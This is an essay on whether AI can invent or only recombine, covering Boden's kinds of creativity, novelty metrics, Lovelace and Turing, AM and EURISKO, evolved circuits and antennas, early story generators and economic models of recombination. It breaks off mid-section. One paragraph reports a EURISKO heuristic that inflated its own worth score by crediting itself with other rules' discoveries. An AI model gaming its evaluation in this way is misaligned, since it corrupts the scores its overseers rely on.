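# Whether AI Can Only Recombine What Exists, or Can Invent Technologies, Tactics and Stories

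## What the claim says and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write stories, propose scientific hypotheses and design software, and people disagree about whether any of this is invention. Some argue that computers create only by recombination, meaning that they arrange parts that already exist, so real novelty in technology, strategy or storytelling has to come from people. Others reply that people recombine too, and that any difference between human and machine creation is one of degree.

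Angus Fletcher, a professor of story science at Ohio State University, made an unusually strong claim about the limits of computers in the abstract of *Storythinking*, a talk of 1 September 2021. He wrote that humans create by "reverse-engineering tools or behaviors to accomplish new actions", while AI creates by "mix-and-matching pieces of preexisting structures" and labelling which combinations go with good results and which with bad (Fletcher, 2021). He concluded that AI "cannot (and will never)" learn to innovate technology or tactics, or to generate narratives. His examples of narratives are novels, business plans and scientific hypotheses. He also took this limit as a reason to doubt that there is such a thing as general intelligence, the ability to do well across a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones.

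Whether any of this is true depends largely on what counts as a piece and how strongly one reads "cannot".

### How machines produce new things

Fletcher describes AI as mixing pieces and labelling the results. This closely resembles generate and test, a procedure that produces many candidates, scores them, and keeps or varies the best. In *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden described evolutionary programs that work this way. Such a program makes random changes to its own rules, and the best of the resulting structures become the parents of the next generation. In programs that evolved coloured images, a person, sometimes a gallery visitor, chose the best images. In drug design, chemists could often state what they wanted clearly enough for the program to choose. Boden thought it was harder to specify what makes a result good than to generate candidates.

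Reinforcement learning is training that makes actions more likely when reward follows them. A game-playing program might begin with nearly random moves. After each game, the training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers so that moves that tended to lead to wins become more frequent. When the program plays against versions of itself, researchers call the method self-play. Generate and test produces a good candidate, while reinforcement learning produces a program that has become better at generating good candidates.

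A large language model is a neural network (a mathematical function with very many adjustable values) that engineers train to predict text. They cut the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a run of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts its values so that the probabilities fit the text better. To write, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the run and repeats. Developers usually train the model further by reinforcement learning. Fletcher's account fits this later stage better, because text prediction alone includes no labels for good or bad combinations.

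### Boden's kinds of creativity

Most writers on the subject borrow their vocabulary from Boden, who defined a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. The value requirement matters because a program that shuffles words at random produces endless new combinations that nobody wants.

An idea can be new to whoever produces it or new to history. Suppose that a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her idea is new to her, although Shakespeare had it first, and Boden would credit her with real imagination. Shakespeare's line was, as far as anyone knows, also new to history when he wrote it. A psychologist who studies how minds come up with ideas is interested in the first kind of novelty. A claim that AI cannot innovate needs the second, stricter standard, because otherwise a machine could refute it by independently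 reinventing something that already exists.

Boden then distinguished three ways new ideas arise. One of them, combinational creativity, joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Her standard example is Shakespeare's image of sleep as a knitter. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she explained that the image works because the knitter is mending a torn garment rather than making a new one, and sleep mends a worried mind.

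Exploratory creativity happens inside what Boden called a conceptual space, the set of things that the accepted rules of a field or style allow. A street artist who draws a new face every day in the same style is exploring such a space. Some spaces are small enough to exhaust, as players have done with the moves in noughts and crosses, but people could never write every possible sonnet.

Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space, making possible ideas that the old rules excluded. Boden's example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring. The old rule, that every organic molecule is a string of carbon atoms, excluded this. His proposal opened up the field of aromatic chemistry.

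*Universe of Thoughts* (2025), a proposal for making language models reason more creatively, restates the scheme as operations in a search. Combination changes where a solution's structure comes from, exploration changes the candidate solution but keeps the rules, and transformation changes the rules that decide which solutions are allowed. In these terms, the charge that AI "only recombines" might mean that it never transforms, which is a serious criticism, or, more harshly, that it doesn't explore either and only joins familiar ideas.

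Neither version implies that combining is easy. Boden thought in 2009 that it was the hardest of the three for a computer, because finding an apt link between two ideas takes a vast store of everyday and cultural knowledge that no program then had. That judgement now looks dated. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025, later revised to include models from 2026), Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues gave 35 language models and 75 people pairs of unrelated things and asked for associations, analogies and blends between them. On every task, nearly every model scored higher than the people. In one small invention, a model given a blue whale and a mattress compared the barnacles on the whale's skin to the dust mites in the mattress cover, and adapted the vacuum cleaner into a drone that grooms whales. One weakness was that about one in five of the concepts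 that models invented for a given item reused properties that another model had invented.

The line between exploring and transforming is partly a matter of judgment. Boden conceded that any change of rule, however trivial, makes possible some structure that was impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether a given change is superficial or fundamental. Others have described transformation as exploration one level up, through a space of possible rules. Boden resisted this because exploring, unlike transforming, leaves all the original rules unchanged. Because of this dispute, a critic and a defender of AI can classify the same result differently without disagreeing about any fact.

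*Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) raises a more hostile objection, treating the whole taxonomy as outgrown. It argues that academics keep Boden's terms because the terms make AI look like a tool, by turning the three kinds of creativity into "sophisticated search" and sophisticated search into "not really creative". Some people may well use the terms that way, but Boden did not. Her 2009 article maintains that AI can model all three kinds, in some cases with impressive results.

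### How large is a piece?

How much the claim rules out depends on what counts as a piece. If the pieces are letters and punctuation marks, every English novelist only recombines, and the claim rules out no novel. The same is nearly true of words, since novelists coin few of them. If the pieces are whole plots, the claim is much stronger, because an AI system could then only splice together existing stories, and a single good AI story with a new plot would refute it. Technology works the same way. Engineers build digital chips from logic gates, which are elementary switching circuits, so at that scale every chip designer only recombines. At the scale of the whole device, the claim implies that AI will never produce a machine whose working parts are new.

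The Creativity Index shows how much the answer depends on the size of the piece. In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) tried to rebuild texts from snippets that already existed on the web. They chose a minimum snippet length, L, and defined a text's L-uniqueness as the share of its words that belong to no matching snippet of L words or more. For example, if the first six words of a ten-word sentence appear on the web in that order, but no run of five or more words that includes any of the last four does, the sentence's L-uniqueness is 40% when L is 5 and 100% when L is 7.

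- With L = 1, every word has a match, and the uniqueness is 0.
- With L = 5, the six-word run counts as borrowed and the other four words as new, which gives 0.4.
- With L = 7, nothing matches, and the uniqueness is 1.

The same sentence counts as wholly unoriginal, partly new or wholly new, depending on the length L that the investigator picks. As L grows, the uniqueness of a given text stays the same or rises. Because the choice of L is arbitrary, the index adds up the results over a range of lengths, usually 5 to 12 words.

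Besides choosing a snippet length, an investigator has to decide when two snippets count as the same. Lu and colleagues compared extracts from novels by human authors with extracts by OLMo, an open language model of the time, using snippets of at least 11 words. When only exact matches counted, the human text scored 3.7% higher on uniqueness. When close paraphrases also counted, the lead grew to 16.3%. The models in that comparison are long out of date, but the method is sensitive to the matching rule whichever models are tested.

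Novel phrasing also doesn't show whether the ideas are novel. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, a 2025 analysis of such measures, notes that rare word sequences mostly indicate unusual phrasing, and that an original idea can be expressed in ordinary sentences. For *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), expert writers made 8,618 annotations of human and AI text. Of the expressions in the top quarter for novelty of phrasing, they judged only about 9% to be creative. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi collected readers' ratings of 200 short stories, half written by people and half by models. The Creativity Index had almost no correlation with the readers' ratings of creativity (0.07, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

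In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) compared whole stories, asking which of two had a narrative closer to that of a reference story written to the same prompt. When the reference was by a person and the other two were by another person and a model, the other person's story was judged closer only 30.8% of the time. When the reference was by a model, a second story by the same model was judged closer than the alternative in roughly 80 to 90% of comparisons for most of the ten models. This is evidence of homogeneity, the tendency of many outputs to resemble each other, but not quite of recombination, since a writer could produce the same plot a hundred times without having taken it from anyone.

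Popular arguments tend not to specify how large the recombined pieces are. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, tweeted that everything creative is "a remix of things that happened in the past", plus "epsilon", the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. The Algorithmic Bridge's *ChatGPT Is the Perfect Creative Machine*, which quotes the tweet, objects that the epsilon is exactly what ChatGPT lacks. Neither specifies the size of the pieces being remixed, so nobody can tell how small the remainder is. The philosopher Zappulli, in *Chinese philosophy exposes the limits of AI creativity*, switches from one size to another. He describes Boden's theory as one in which people combine ideas, then writes that language models do exactly this when they compose tokens. But a token may be a fragment of a word, so showing that a system builds its text from tokens doesn't show whether the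 ideas in the text are old. Freethought Blogs' *What does it mean that AI is "remixing existing work"?* argues that combining a sentence each from Dickens, Shakespeare and Twain would be regurgitation, while combining a word from each is just how language works. The post concludes that "AI is just remixing" and "all art is just remixing" are both too vague to verify.

Fletcher's abstract also doesn't specify the size of the "pieces of preexisting structures", but his list of excluded products narrows the range. The pieces cannot be as small as letters or logic gates, because then the claim would rule out new tactics and new technologies for people as well.

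### How strong is "cannot"?

The weakest reading is that today's systems do not invent. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took this position in a 2019 book. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) quotes her view that a computer could in principle be creative but that "no existing computer" was, because being creative includes being able to judge what one has made. If the claim is about products, one good example from a current system refutes this reading, provided that the result is valuable and new to history at a stated size of piece. The reading also dates quickly, because an observation about the models of 2019 or 2021 is weak evidence about those of December 2026.

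A stronger version of the claim is that a system trained in this way cannot invent, whatever its size. Budd and Scarfe come close to it. They quote a textbook that says neural networks "interpolate well within the space of their training" but do not extrapolate well beyond it, meaning that they do well between known examples and poorly outside them. They do not deny that other processes could work. Refuting this claim takes more evidence than refuting the weak one. An investigator has to show that the new element was absent from the training data, and that it came from the training rather than from a person who chose the best of many attempts or a separate program that searched and checked. A success by a system trained through self-play would not refute a claim about systems trained to predict text.

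On its strongest reading, the claim is that no computer can invent, however anyone programs or trains it. Zappulli holds that real creativity requires a living body that interacts with the world. Fletcher's "never" applies to computers rather than to all machines, since his abstract allows for "other mechanical forms of AI" on non-computer hardware that humans have yet to invent. A single computer that invents something, by any method, would refute the claim that no computer can. Proving that claim requires an argument based on what computers are, because however many systems fail, the next may succeed.

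The claim that AI "cannot" invent can also be made in a form that no evidence could refute. Boden separated the factual claim that a computer could never perform as if it were creative from the philosophical claim that it would not "really" be creative even if it matched the best human work. The psychologist Mark Runco, whom Budd and Scarfe discuss, makes the philosophical kind of claim. He grants that AI has produced original and effective things, but calls the result "pseudo-creativity" because intrinsic motivation and the expression of lived experience are missing. Fletcher's 2021 claim is mostly of the factual kind, because it concerns how far AI can "replicate the products of human thinking", and other people can examine products such as a tactic, a business plan or a novel.

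## Lovelace's objection and the first programs built to create, 1843 to 2006

People disputed whether a computer could originate anything before anyone had built one. In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that would take its instructions from punched cards. He never completed it. Ada Lovelace translated an article about the design by the engineer Luigi Menabrea and added long notes, published together as *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq* (1843). In the last note, she warned against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers and wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", but could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

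Lovelace pointed out that the engine could produce results nobody had worked out before, because it needed only the series of operations that led to them. She also thought that it "might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music" if somebody could express the relations between musical sounds in a suitable form. But she denied that it could supply the method. A person had to do the analysis and put it on the cards, which leaves the originality with the person.

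### Turing's replies

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) gave several replies to Lovelace's objection. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had described the machines of her time and had not shown that no machine could ever learn. He added that Babbage's Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage, enough speed and the right program, it could mimic any digital machine that could originate something. The limits of today's programs therefore don't prove that computers in general have the same limits.

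Turing also answered two variants of the objection. The first was that a machine can never do anything "really new". He replied that nobody can be certain that their own original work did not grow out of something they were taught, or from following well-known general principles. The second was that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated in a hurry what they would do. He expected critics to credit the surprise to his own mind, and answered that recognising something as surprising takes the same mental act whether it comes from a person, a book or a machine.

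The reply about surprise is the weaker of the two, since a dice roll can also surprise people. But Turing based it on a serious point, that people wrongly assume anyone who knows a set of facts also knows everything that follows from them.

Turing's discussion of learning machines weakens Lovelace's argument more. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments, as in reinforcement learning. He compared the experimenter's repeated attempts to build a good child machine to evolution, with changes to the machine as mutations and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. The machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it. It is then odd to say that the machine does only what people know how to order it to do, because they ordered the learning without knowing what it would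 produce. Turing had little evidence for any of this in 1950. He had taught one child machine a few things, but by a method he thought too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

### The Lovelace test

Half a century later, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci proposed an alternative to Turing's test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). They thought that Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, had encouraged programmers to use tricks. A system passes their Lovelace test if it produces something and its human architect cannot explain how it did so.

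The test does exclude programs that are merely unpredictable. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict from its answers how it would respond to an untried number. The program fails the test because Turing could explain its answers, even if an observer could not.

According to R&D World, the computer scientist Mark Riedl objected that the 2001 Lovelace test lacks clear or measurable parameters. He proposed a successor, Lovelace 2.0, in which an evaluator sets explicit constraints for the artefact and doesn't have to judge whether the result is surprising. The 2001 test also measures the designer's knowledge as much as the machine's work. A program could pass when it first runs and fail a month later with the same output, because its designer had spent the month studying it.

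### AM and EURISKO

In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat completed AM, a program meant to make mathematical discoveries. It started with about a hundred sketchy concepts from elementary set theory and 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb about what is worth trying. The heuristics added tasks to a queue, with reasons for doing each one. For example, one task might be to look for generalisations of prime numbers because primes had turned out to be useful. According to Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977), AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts in an hour, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. It also rediscovered the theorem that every whole number above 1 factors into primes in only one way.

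AM stored each concept as a short piece of Lisp code that tested whether something was an example of it. The code for "set of sets", for instance, checked that an object was a set and that every member of it was a set. To generalise the concept, AM could replace "set" with "list" in the code, which gave a test for lists of lists. It then treated the altered code as the definition of a new concept, looked for examples and tried to find regularities among them. AM was recombining and mutating very small pieces of code, and for a while a large share of the results made mathematical sense.

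Then AM's results got worse. Lenat at first blamed a shortage of heuristics, since the ones he had written for set theory gave poor guidance in the new fields AM had reached. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) puts much more weight on representation, the language in which the program writes its concepts down. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) explains that Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so many useful mathematical ideas take only a line or two of code, and a small change to one often produces another. As AM built concepts out of earlier ones, its definitions grew to half a page, and a small change to code that long rarely produces anything meaningful. Lisp's designer had unintentionally supplied some of the mathematics, and Lenat wrote that AM's success looked much more like a fluke in this light.

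Lenat's next program, EURISKO, was supposed to find new heuristics as well as new concepts. He first tried applying AM's heuristics to one another, with terrible results, because many of them contained more than a page of code. Over six years he broke the heuristics into dozens of labelled fields, such as the conditions for using a rule and the concepts it should define. The average chunk of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small changes began to produce useful rules again.

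EURISKO stored heuristics in the same format as every other concept, so one heuristic could alter another. In one case, it followed a rule to generalise any heuristic that had often succeeded, and changed an "and" in one heuristic's conditions to an "or". The new version's conditions were met far more often, but it was never relevant. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One that lasted forbade replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

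The same freedom produced some odd failures. EURISKO scored each heuristic for its worth, and one new heuristic quickly rose almost to the maximum of 1,000. Lenat found that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture. To prevent this kind of failure, he had to stop the program from changing part of its code. Another heuristic was a rule to delete all machine-made heuristics as terrible, and it was among the first that EURISKO deleted.

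In mathematics, EURISKO considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and kept 200 as interesting, but it found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. It did better with three-dimensional computer chips, where it found a simple device that computes two logical functions at once. The size of the building blocks mattered here too. When Lenat's team described chips in terms of charge carriers and regions of treated silicon, EURISKO soon reinvented standard components such as the MOSFET transistor, because these were short expressions in the team's language for describing chips. James Gibbons, an engineer at Stanford, decided that this level of description was too low, and the team moved to larger building blocks before EURISKO found the new device.

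### The Traveller fleets

EURISKO's best-known success came in a tournament of the science-fiction war game Traveller. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to design a fleet. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes players working through hundreds of pages of rules and weighing some fifty factors for a single ship.

Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game's rules, along with a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO then varied the fleets, discarded illegal designs and simulated battles between the rest. After each battle it compared the two fleets, wrote rules that would have favoured the winner, and used them to guide the next changes. The changes were random at first, but the program soon had rules that favoured more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour.

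The fleet that Lenat entered in 1981 had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with large numbers of small missiles. A typical opponent had about twenty big ships with one enormous gun each. After one exchange of fire, EURISKO's side would have about 81 ships left against 15, and after four, about 46 against 1. The fleet also included a tiny, fast ship that almost nothing could hit. The idea came from a simulation in which one side's only survivor was a lifeboat that the enemy could not destroy. In the final, Lenat explained to his opponent that if EURISKO were losing, this ship could hold the line while the others withdrew for repairs before restarting the battle. The opponent surrendered without fighting.

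The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to remove these loopholes. EURISKO could still use its more general lessons, including that the best design was usually almost as extreme as the rules allowed. Its new fleet was mostly fast ships with no armour, and it won again.

Neither Lenat nor anyone else connected with the program had ever played the game before the first tournament. But Lenat went through EURISKO's results after every twelve hours or so of running, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He divided the credit for the win 60/40 in his own favour, adding that neither he nor the program could have won alone. By his account, EURISKO came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them, while he recognised the importance of the rest.

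These fleets are fairly good evidence of machine invention by the standards of 1981, with two reservations. First, human players had been moving in the same direction. A similar but less extreme fleet came second, and Housman (1982), in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, looked back on a year of tournaments in which plain "rocks" armed with nuclear missiles had beaten the sleek warships that many people had expected to win. Second, EURISKO had found flaws in a rulebook. One rule reduced a damaged ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit reduced the crew to 100, which was still enough. Lenat thought that little of this applied to real navies, and he described the battles as tactically trivial, so EURISKO had invented equipment for a game but hardly any tactics.

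### Circuits and antennas from artificial evolution

Genetic programming, which the computer scientist John Koza developed from the late 1980s, needs far less knowledge of the field than EURISKO did. For an electrical circuit, it works roughly as follows.

1. The researcher supplies a list of components, a set of operations for connecting them, and a formula that scores a circuit's behaviour.
2. The computer assembles a population of random programs, each of which is a set of instructions for building a circuit.
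3. A simulator calculates how each circuit would behave, and the formula scores it.
4. The computer picks parents, favouring those with high scores. It copies some unchanged, alters a random part of others, and swaps sections between pairs.
5. It repeats the scoring and breeding for many generations.

Of all the methods in AI, this one may come closest to Fletcher's description. The swapping step is recombination in the most literal sense.

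Genetic programming nevertheless produced patented inventions. In one early project, Koza's group asked for a filter that passes low frequencies and blocks high ones, and four of the resulting circuits corresponded to inventions patented between 1917 and 1936. The group later listed 21 cases in which genetic programming had matched a patented invention, six of them analog circuits with patents issued after January 2000. Eleven of the 21 results would infringe the patents, while the other ten do the same job in a different way, without infringing. By 2010, Koza had counted at least 76 results that could compete with human work, in fields from optics to quantum computing (*Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*).

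The infringing designs were not new, but the program had no library of patents to copy from and no good existing design to start from. It built a patentable circuit from resistors and capacitors using only recombination and scoring. The non-infringing designs are better candidates for novelty, at least in how they arrange their parts. In both groups, though, a person had already decided what the device should do.

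Koza's circuits evolved in a simulator, so they could use only the physics programmed into it. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex removed that restriction by using a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections can be reset by loading a string of bits. *Whatever happened to evolvable hardware?* describes his task as making one corner of the chip distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Thompson's system loaded each candidate string of 1,800 bits into the real chip, measured how well it did, and bred new strings from the better ones. After about 3,500 rounds the chip distinguished the tones well. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), it used no external components and had no clock, the regular pulse that keeps ordinary digital circuits in step.

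The finished circuit occupied a grid of 100 cells, many of which it did not need. Some cells had no wired path to the parts doing the work, yet when Thompson fixed them at a constant value, the circuit performed worse. They must have influenced the rest through some physical property of the chip other than its wiring. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) presented the result as evidence that evolution could explore beyond conventional design methods. The logic cells were all standard parts, but the circuit also depended on physical effects that no designer would have listed among those parts.

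Thompson's chip also reveals an ambiguity in the Lovelace test. Thompson could explain every step of the search that produced the circuit, but not how the circuit worked. Whether the chip passes depends on whether the designer has to explain the search or the circuit itself.

NASA put an antenna designed by evolutionary algorithms into space. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* describes how engineers used two such algorithms to design an antenna for the three small satellites of the Space Technology 5 mission. One algorithm evolved branching instructions for building the antenna, and the other evolved a list of numbers describing its shape. The engineers built the best antenna from each. According to Hornby, Lohn and Linden, both outperformed the mission contractor's hand-designed antenna. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared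 with about five for the conventional one.

NASA then changed the satellites' planned orbit, which changed the requirements for the antenna. The engineers adjusted the scoring formula and had a new design within a few weeks. The satellites launched on 22 March 2006. The antenna looked like a bent paper clip, and its engineers thought an expert would have been unlikely to come up with it. The design meets a demanding standard for invention, since its shape was new, it worked, and a paying customer used it. But it was still a wire antenna and relied on no new principle.

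### Programs that told stories

James Meehan's TALE-SPIN (1977) wrote fables about woodland animals by simulating a small world. Dehn's *Story Generation After TALE-SPIN* (1981) explains that the program modeled the characters' goals, personalities and relationships, and built a story by working out the consequences. In one example, Joe Bear is hungry and wants honey but doesn't know where it is. Irving Bird knows, and will tell him in exchange for a worm. Joe brings the worm, Irving breaks his promise, and Joe threatens to hit him. Irving then reveals that the honey is at the beehive, where Henry Bee gives it to Joe. Each event follows from a goal or an earlier event, so TALE-SPIN was generating narratives if a narrative is just a chain of causes and effects.

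But the user supplied Irving's broken promise, which makes the story worth reading. TALE-SPIN had prompted the user to decide whether Irving would keep his word, and the user answered no. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 5.2*, explains that two of the program's three modes left decisions like this to the audience. The third fixed the facts of the world in advance to make sure the program produced particular stories.

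The program's failures show how little information it had beyond its rules. Futility Closet's *Modern Literature* (2012) reprints one from Meehan, in which a character named Henry wants cheese that he already has. TALE-SPIN ran its usual procedure for getting an object from its owner, with Henry in both roles. Henry considers tricking himself, finds that he is in a position of dominance over himself and refuses to hand over the cheese. He then offers himself a worm for it, and has to ask himself where the worms are. Another failure arose because Meehan had represented gravity as a character. Montfort and Kusnick's *Off the Beaten Plot* cites the resulting tale, in which Henry Ant slips on a river bank.

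BRUTUS, which Selmer Bringsjord and David Ferrucci described in a book in 2000, produced much better prose. In one of its stories, Professor Hart betrays his student Dave, then sits in his office "saddened by Dave's failure", wondering how he could help. The reader realises that Hart has lied to himself about what he did. The blog Grand Text Auto (2008) judged BRUTUS's language and structure to be far beyond those of the earlier story generators it had discussed. MIT Technology Review's *Chess is Too Easy* (1998) introduced the tales as "worthy of a human creator".

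The quality of BRUTUS's stories came from what its makers had put in. They had worked out in advance what betrayal consists of, what outline a story about it should follow and which phrases would sound literary, and BRUTUS filled in these templates. It took four years to develop and avoided the nonsense that TALE-SPIN had written, but its range was narrow. *Nasty bytes in silicon blockbuster* (Radford, 1998) reported that it could write only about betrayal, in about 400 words. Its details were stock ones, such as ivy-covered clock towers and framed diplomas.

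Bringsjord and Ferrucci believed that human literary creativity is beyond computation, and they built BRUTUS only to appear creative. Bringsjord said on WNYC's *The Computer As Artist* that BRUTUS had a "bag of tricks" for convincing readers that something deep was going on. Because he knew how every trick worked, BRUTUS failed his own Lovelace test. An older program that wrote murder mysteries had much the same problem. According to *Story Generator Algorithms*, its stories differed only in who killed whom, with what and why, and in who found out.

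### How much the programmer supplied, and why the novelty ran out

Ranking these programs by how much their makers contributed, with BRUTUS at one end and Thompson's chip at the other, is difficult because the contributions took different forms. BRUTUS's makers supplied the content. Koza supplied components and a scoring formula, and NASA's engineers revised theirs when the mission changed. Lenat supplied concepts, heuristics and a daily inspection, and in AM he also benefited from a programming language that happened to suit mathematics. His 60/40 split is an honest estimate, but there is no agreed unit for measuring such shares.

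Removing the contributions one at a time and rerunning the program would have been a better test, but nobody did this for AM. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success because its behaviour was interesting and novel, but also a methodological failure because no follow-up studies established what had caused its successes and failures. Lenat and Brown's explanation fits what happened and is supported by EURISKO's improvement after Lenat shortened its chunks of code, but it remains an explanation after the fact.

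None of these programs kept producing new things indefinitely. Haase (1987) wrote in *Discovery Systems* that AM had made superintelligent machines seem close, but that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared". Meehan recalled in an interview with Grand Text Auto (2006) that TALE-SPIN became simpler with each revision, until it was "just cranking out the stories". He said the interesting part had been watching what it would do in the early days.

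Lenat and Brown's account suggests one reason is that a program can exhaust the ideas that are short in its language, and then needs a new language. EURISKO could extend its own language a little, adding on average one new kind of field for every seven heuristics it found. Lenat gave a second reason, which applies to any program that tests its ideas in a simulator. With a simulator built on Newton's physics, he wrote, a program might come up with Newton's laws, or with Lagrange's reformulation of them, "but not Einstein's". Thompson avoided that limit by testing on real silicon, but his system stopped once it had solved the one problem he had set.

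## Evidence that people also invent by recombining, 1911 to 2015

Koza's programs rely on recombination, but this counts against them as inventors only if human inventors do something else. Fletcher thinks people invent by reverse-engineering tools and behaviours instead. Most research on innovation suggests that people recombine too. According to *The Variance Paradox* (Ghafouri, 2025), anthropologists, historians, economists, psychologists and sociologists have come to agree that novelty arises from variation, transmission and recombination. Some of them have also tried to model or measure the process.

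### New combinations and crossed ideas

In a German book of 1911, published in English in 1934 as *The Theory of Economic Development*, the economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote that to produce is to combine "materials and forces within our reach", so producing something new means combining them differently. He listed five cases, several of which concern business more than technology: a new good, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of raw materials, and a new organisation of an industry, such as the creation or break-up of a monopoly.

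In Schumpeter's account, a new firm combines labour, materials and tools that already exist, and usually has to draw them away from older uses. But he reserved the term "new combinations" for changes that no series of small adjustments could produce. His example was the railway, which he said could not be created by adding more mail coaches.

Schumpeter's theory explains little about invention itself. It accounts for how railways displaced coaches, but not for how anyone came up with a locomotive. Kurz (2012), in *Schumpeter's New Combinations*, explains that Schumpeter's entrepreneur typically has a talent for picking out the inventions that will sell, while other people do the inventing.

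Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built a mathematical model of economic growth in which new ideas come from crossing old ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses existing plant varieties. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on such models, describes the basic step as combining two existing ideas, spending research money on the combination and, with luck, getting a new idea. Weitzman's example was Thomas Edison, who tried combining thousands of filament materials with the rest of his light-bulb design.

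A stock of n ideas can be crossed in n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 ideas give 4,950 pairs and 200 ideas give 19,900. If a fixed share of the pairs worked and people could try them all, inventions would multiply faster than exponentially. *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* derives the same result from the combination principle. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by generating ideas than by processing an abundance of potential ideas into usable form, which is the testing step of generate and test.

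Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, noted that current growth models had largely dropped the point about combinations, and brought it back. A simplified version of the argument treats the value of each idea as a random draw, with very good draws exponentially rare. The best of N draws then improves only with the logarithm of N. But n ingredients allow 2^n possible recipes, and the logarithm of 2^n is proportional to n. The rapid growth in combinations therefore offsets the rarity of good ones, and growth can continue, provided somebody can find the best recipe among all the others.

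### What a captured phenomenon adds

W. Brian Arthur, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives the most detailed account of invention as combination. *The structure of invention* (Arthur, 2007) defines a technology as a means to fulfil a human purpose. The parts of a technology have their own purposes, so they are technologies too, and so are their parts, sometimes five or six layers down. A jet engine, for example, contains a compressor, which contains a system for setting the angle of its vanes.

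Arthur thought earlier theories of combination were too vague about where the central idea comes from. In 1929, the historian Abbott Payson Usher had treated an act of insight as the central step in invention. He drew partly on an experiment in which chimpanzees picked up a stick to reach fruit. Some later critics of AI think no computer could foresee this kind of new use for an object. But Usher left the circumstances that prompt the insight to chance or to systematic trial and error. Arthur objected that this gives no way to explain or compare inventions such as radar and the jet engine.

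In his own account, Arthur separates phenomena from principles. A phenomenon is a natural effect that exists whether or not anybody uses it. For example, air pressure falls with altitude, and radio waves bounce off metal. A principle is the idea of using a phenomenon for some purpose, such as measuring altitude by air pressure or detecting distant aircraft by their radio echoes. Arthur counts a technology as radically new if it achieves its purpose by a principle new to that purpose. Radar qualifies because it used radio echoes to detect aircraft beyond the horizon, which people in the 1930s had done by listening for their sound. James Watt's steam engine does not qualify, because it added a separate condenser to Thomas Newcomen's engine and kept the same principle. Arthur accepts that some cases are borderline, and that an improvement like Watt's can matter more to the economy than a pure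 invention.

An inventor may start with a need and look for an effect that would meet it, or start with a newly discovered effect and see a use for it. Either way, the inventor then needs working parts, and each part may pose a problem that requires its own invention.

In *Does Technology Evolve?*, Arthur (2009) describes people combining existing building blocks into new ones and occasionally using technologies to capture a newly discovered phenomenon, which then becomes another building block. Radar, for example, relies on the fact that metal reflects radio waves. People could not have learned this by rearranging circuit designs; someone had to observe it, and someone had to see how it could be used. Arthur therefore rejects the idea that radar emerged from random variation of the radio circuits of the 1930s.

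This is probably the best reason to think that invention is more than recombination, and it comes from a leading defender of the combination view. Whether it separates people from machines is less clear. A program connected to instruments might have access to an effect that nobody has described, though one that only rearranges descriptions of existing devices does not. Thompson's evolved chip used physical effects that its designer had not listed, although neither the chip nor the search formed any idea of using them for something else.

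### Building adders from one kind of gate

Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak tested how far combination alone could go. Their 2004 working paper, *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, appeared in the journal *Complexity* in 2006. The technologies in their model are logic circuits. The model usually started with a single component, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise.

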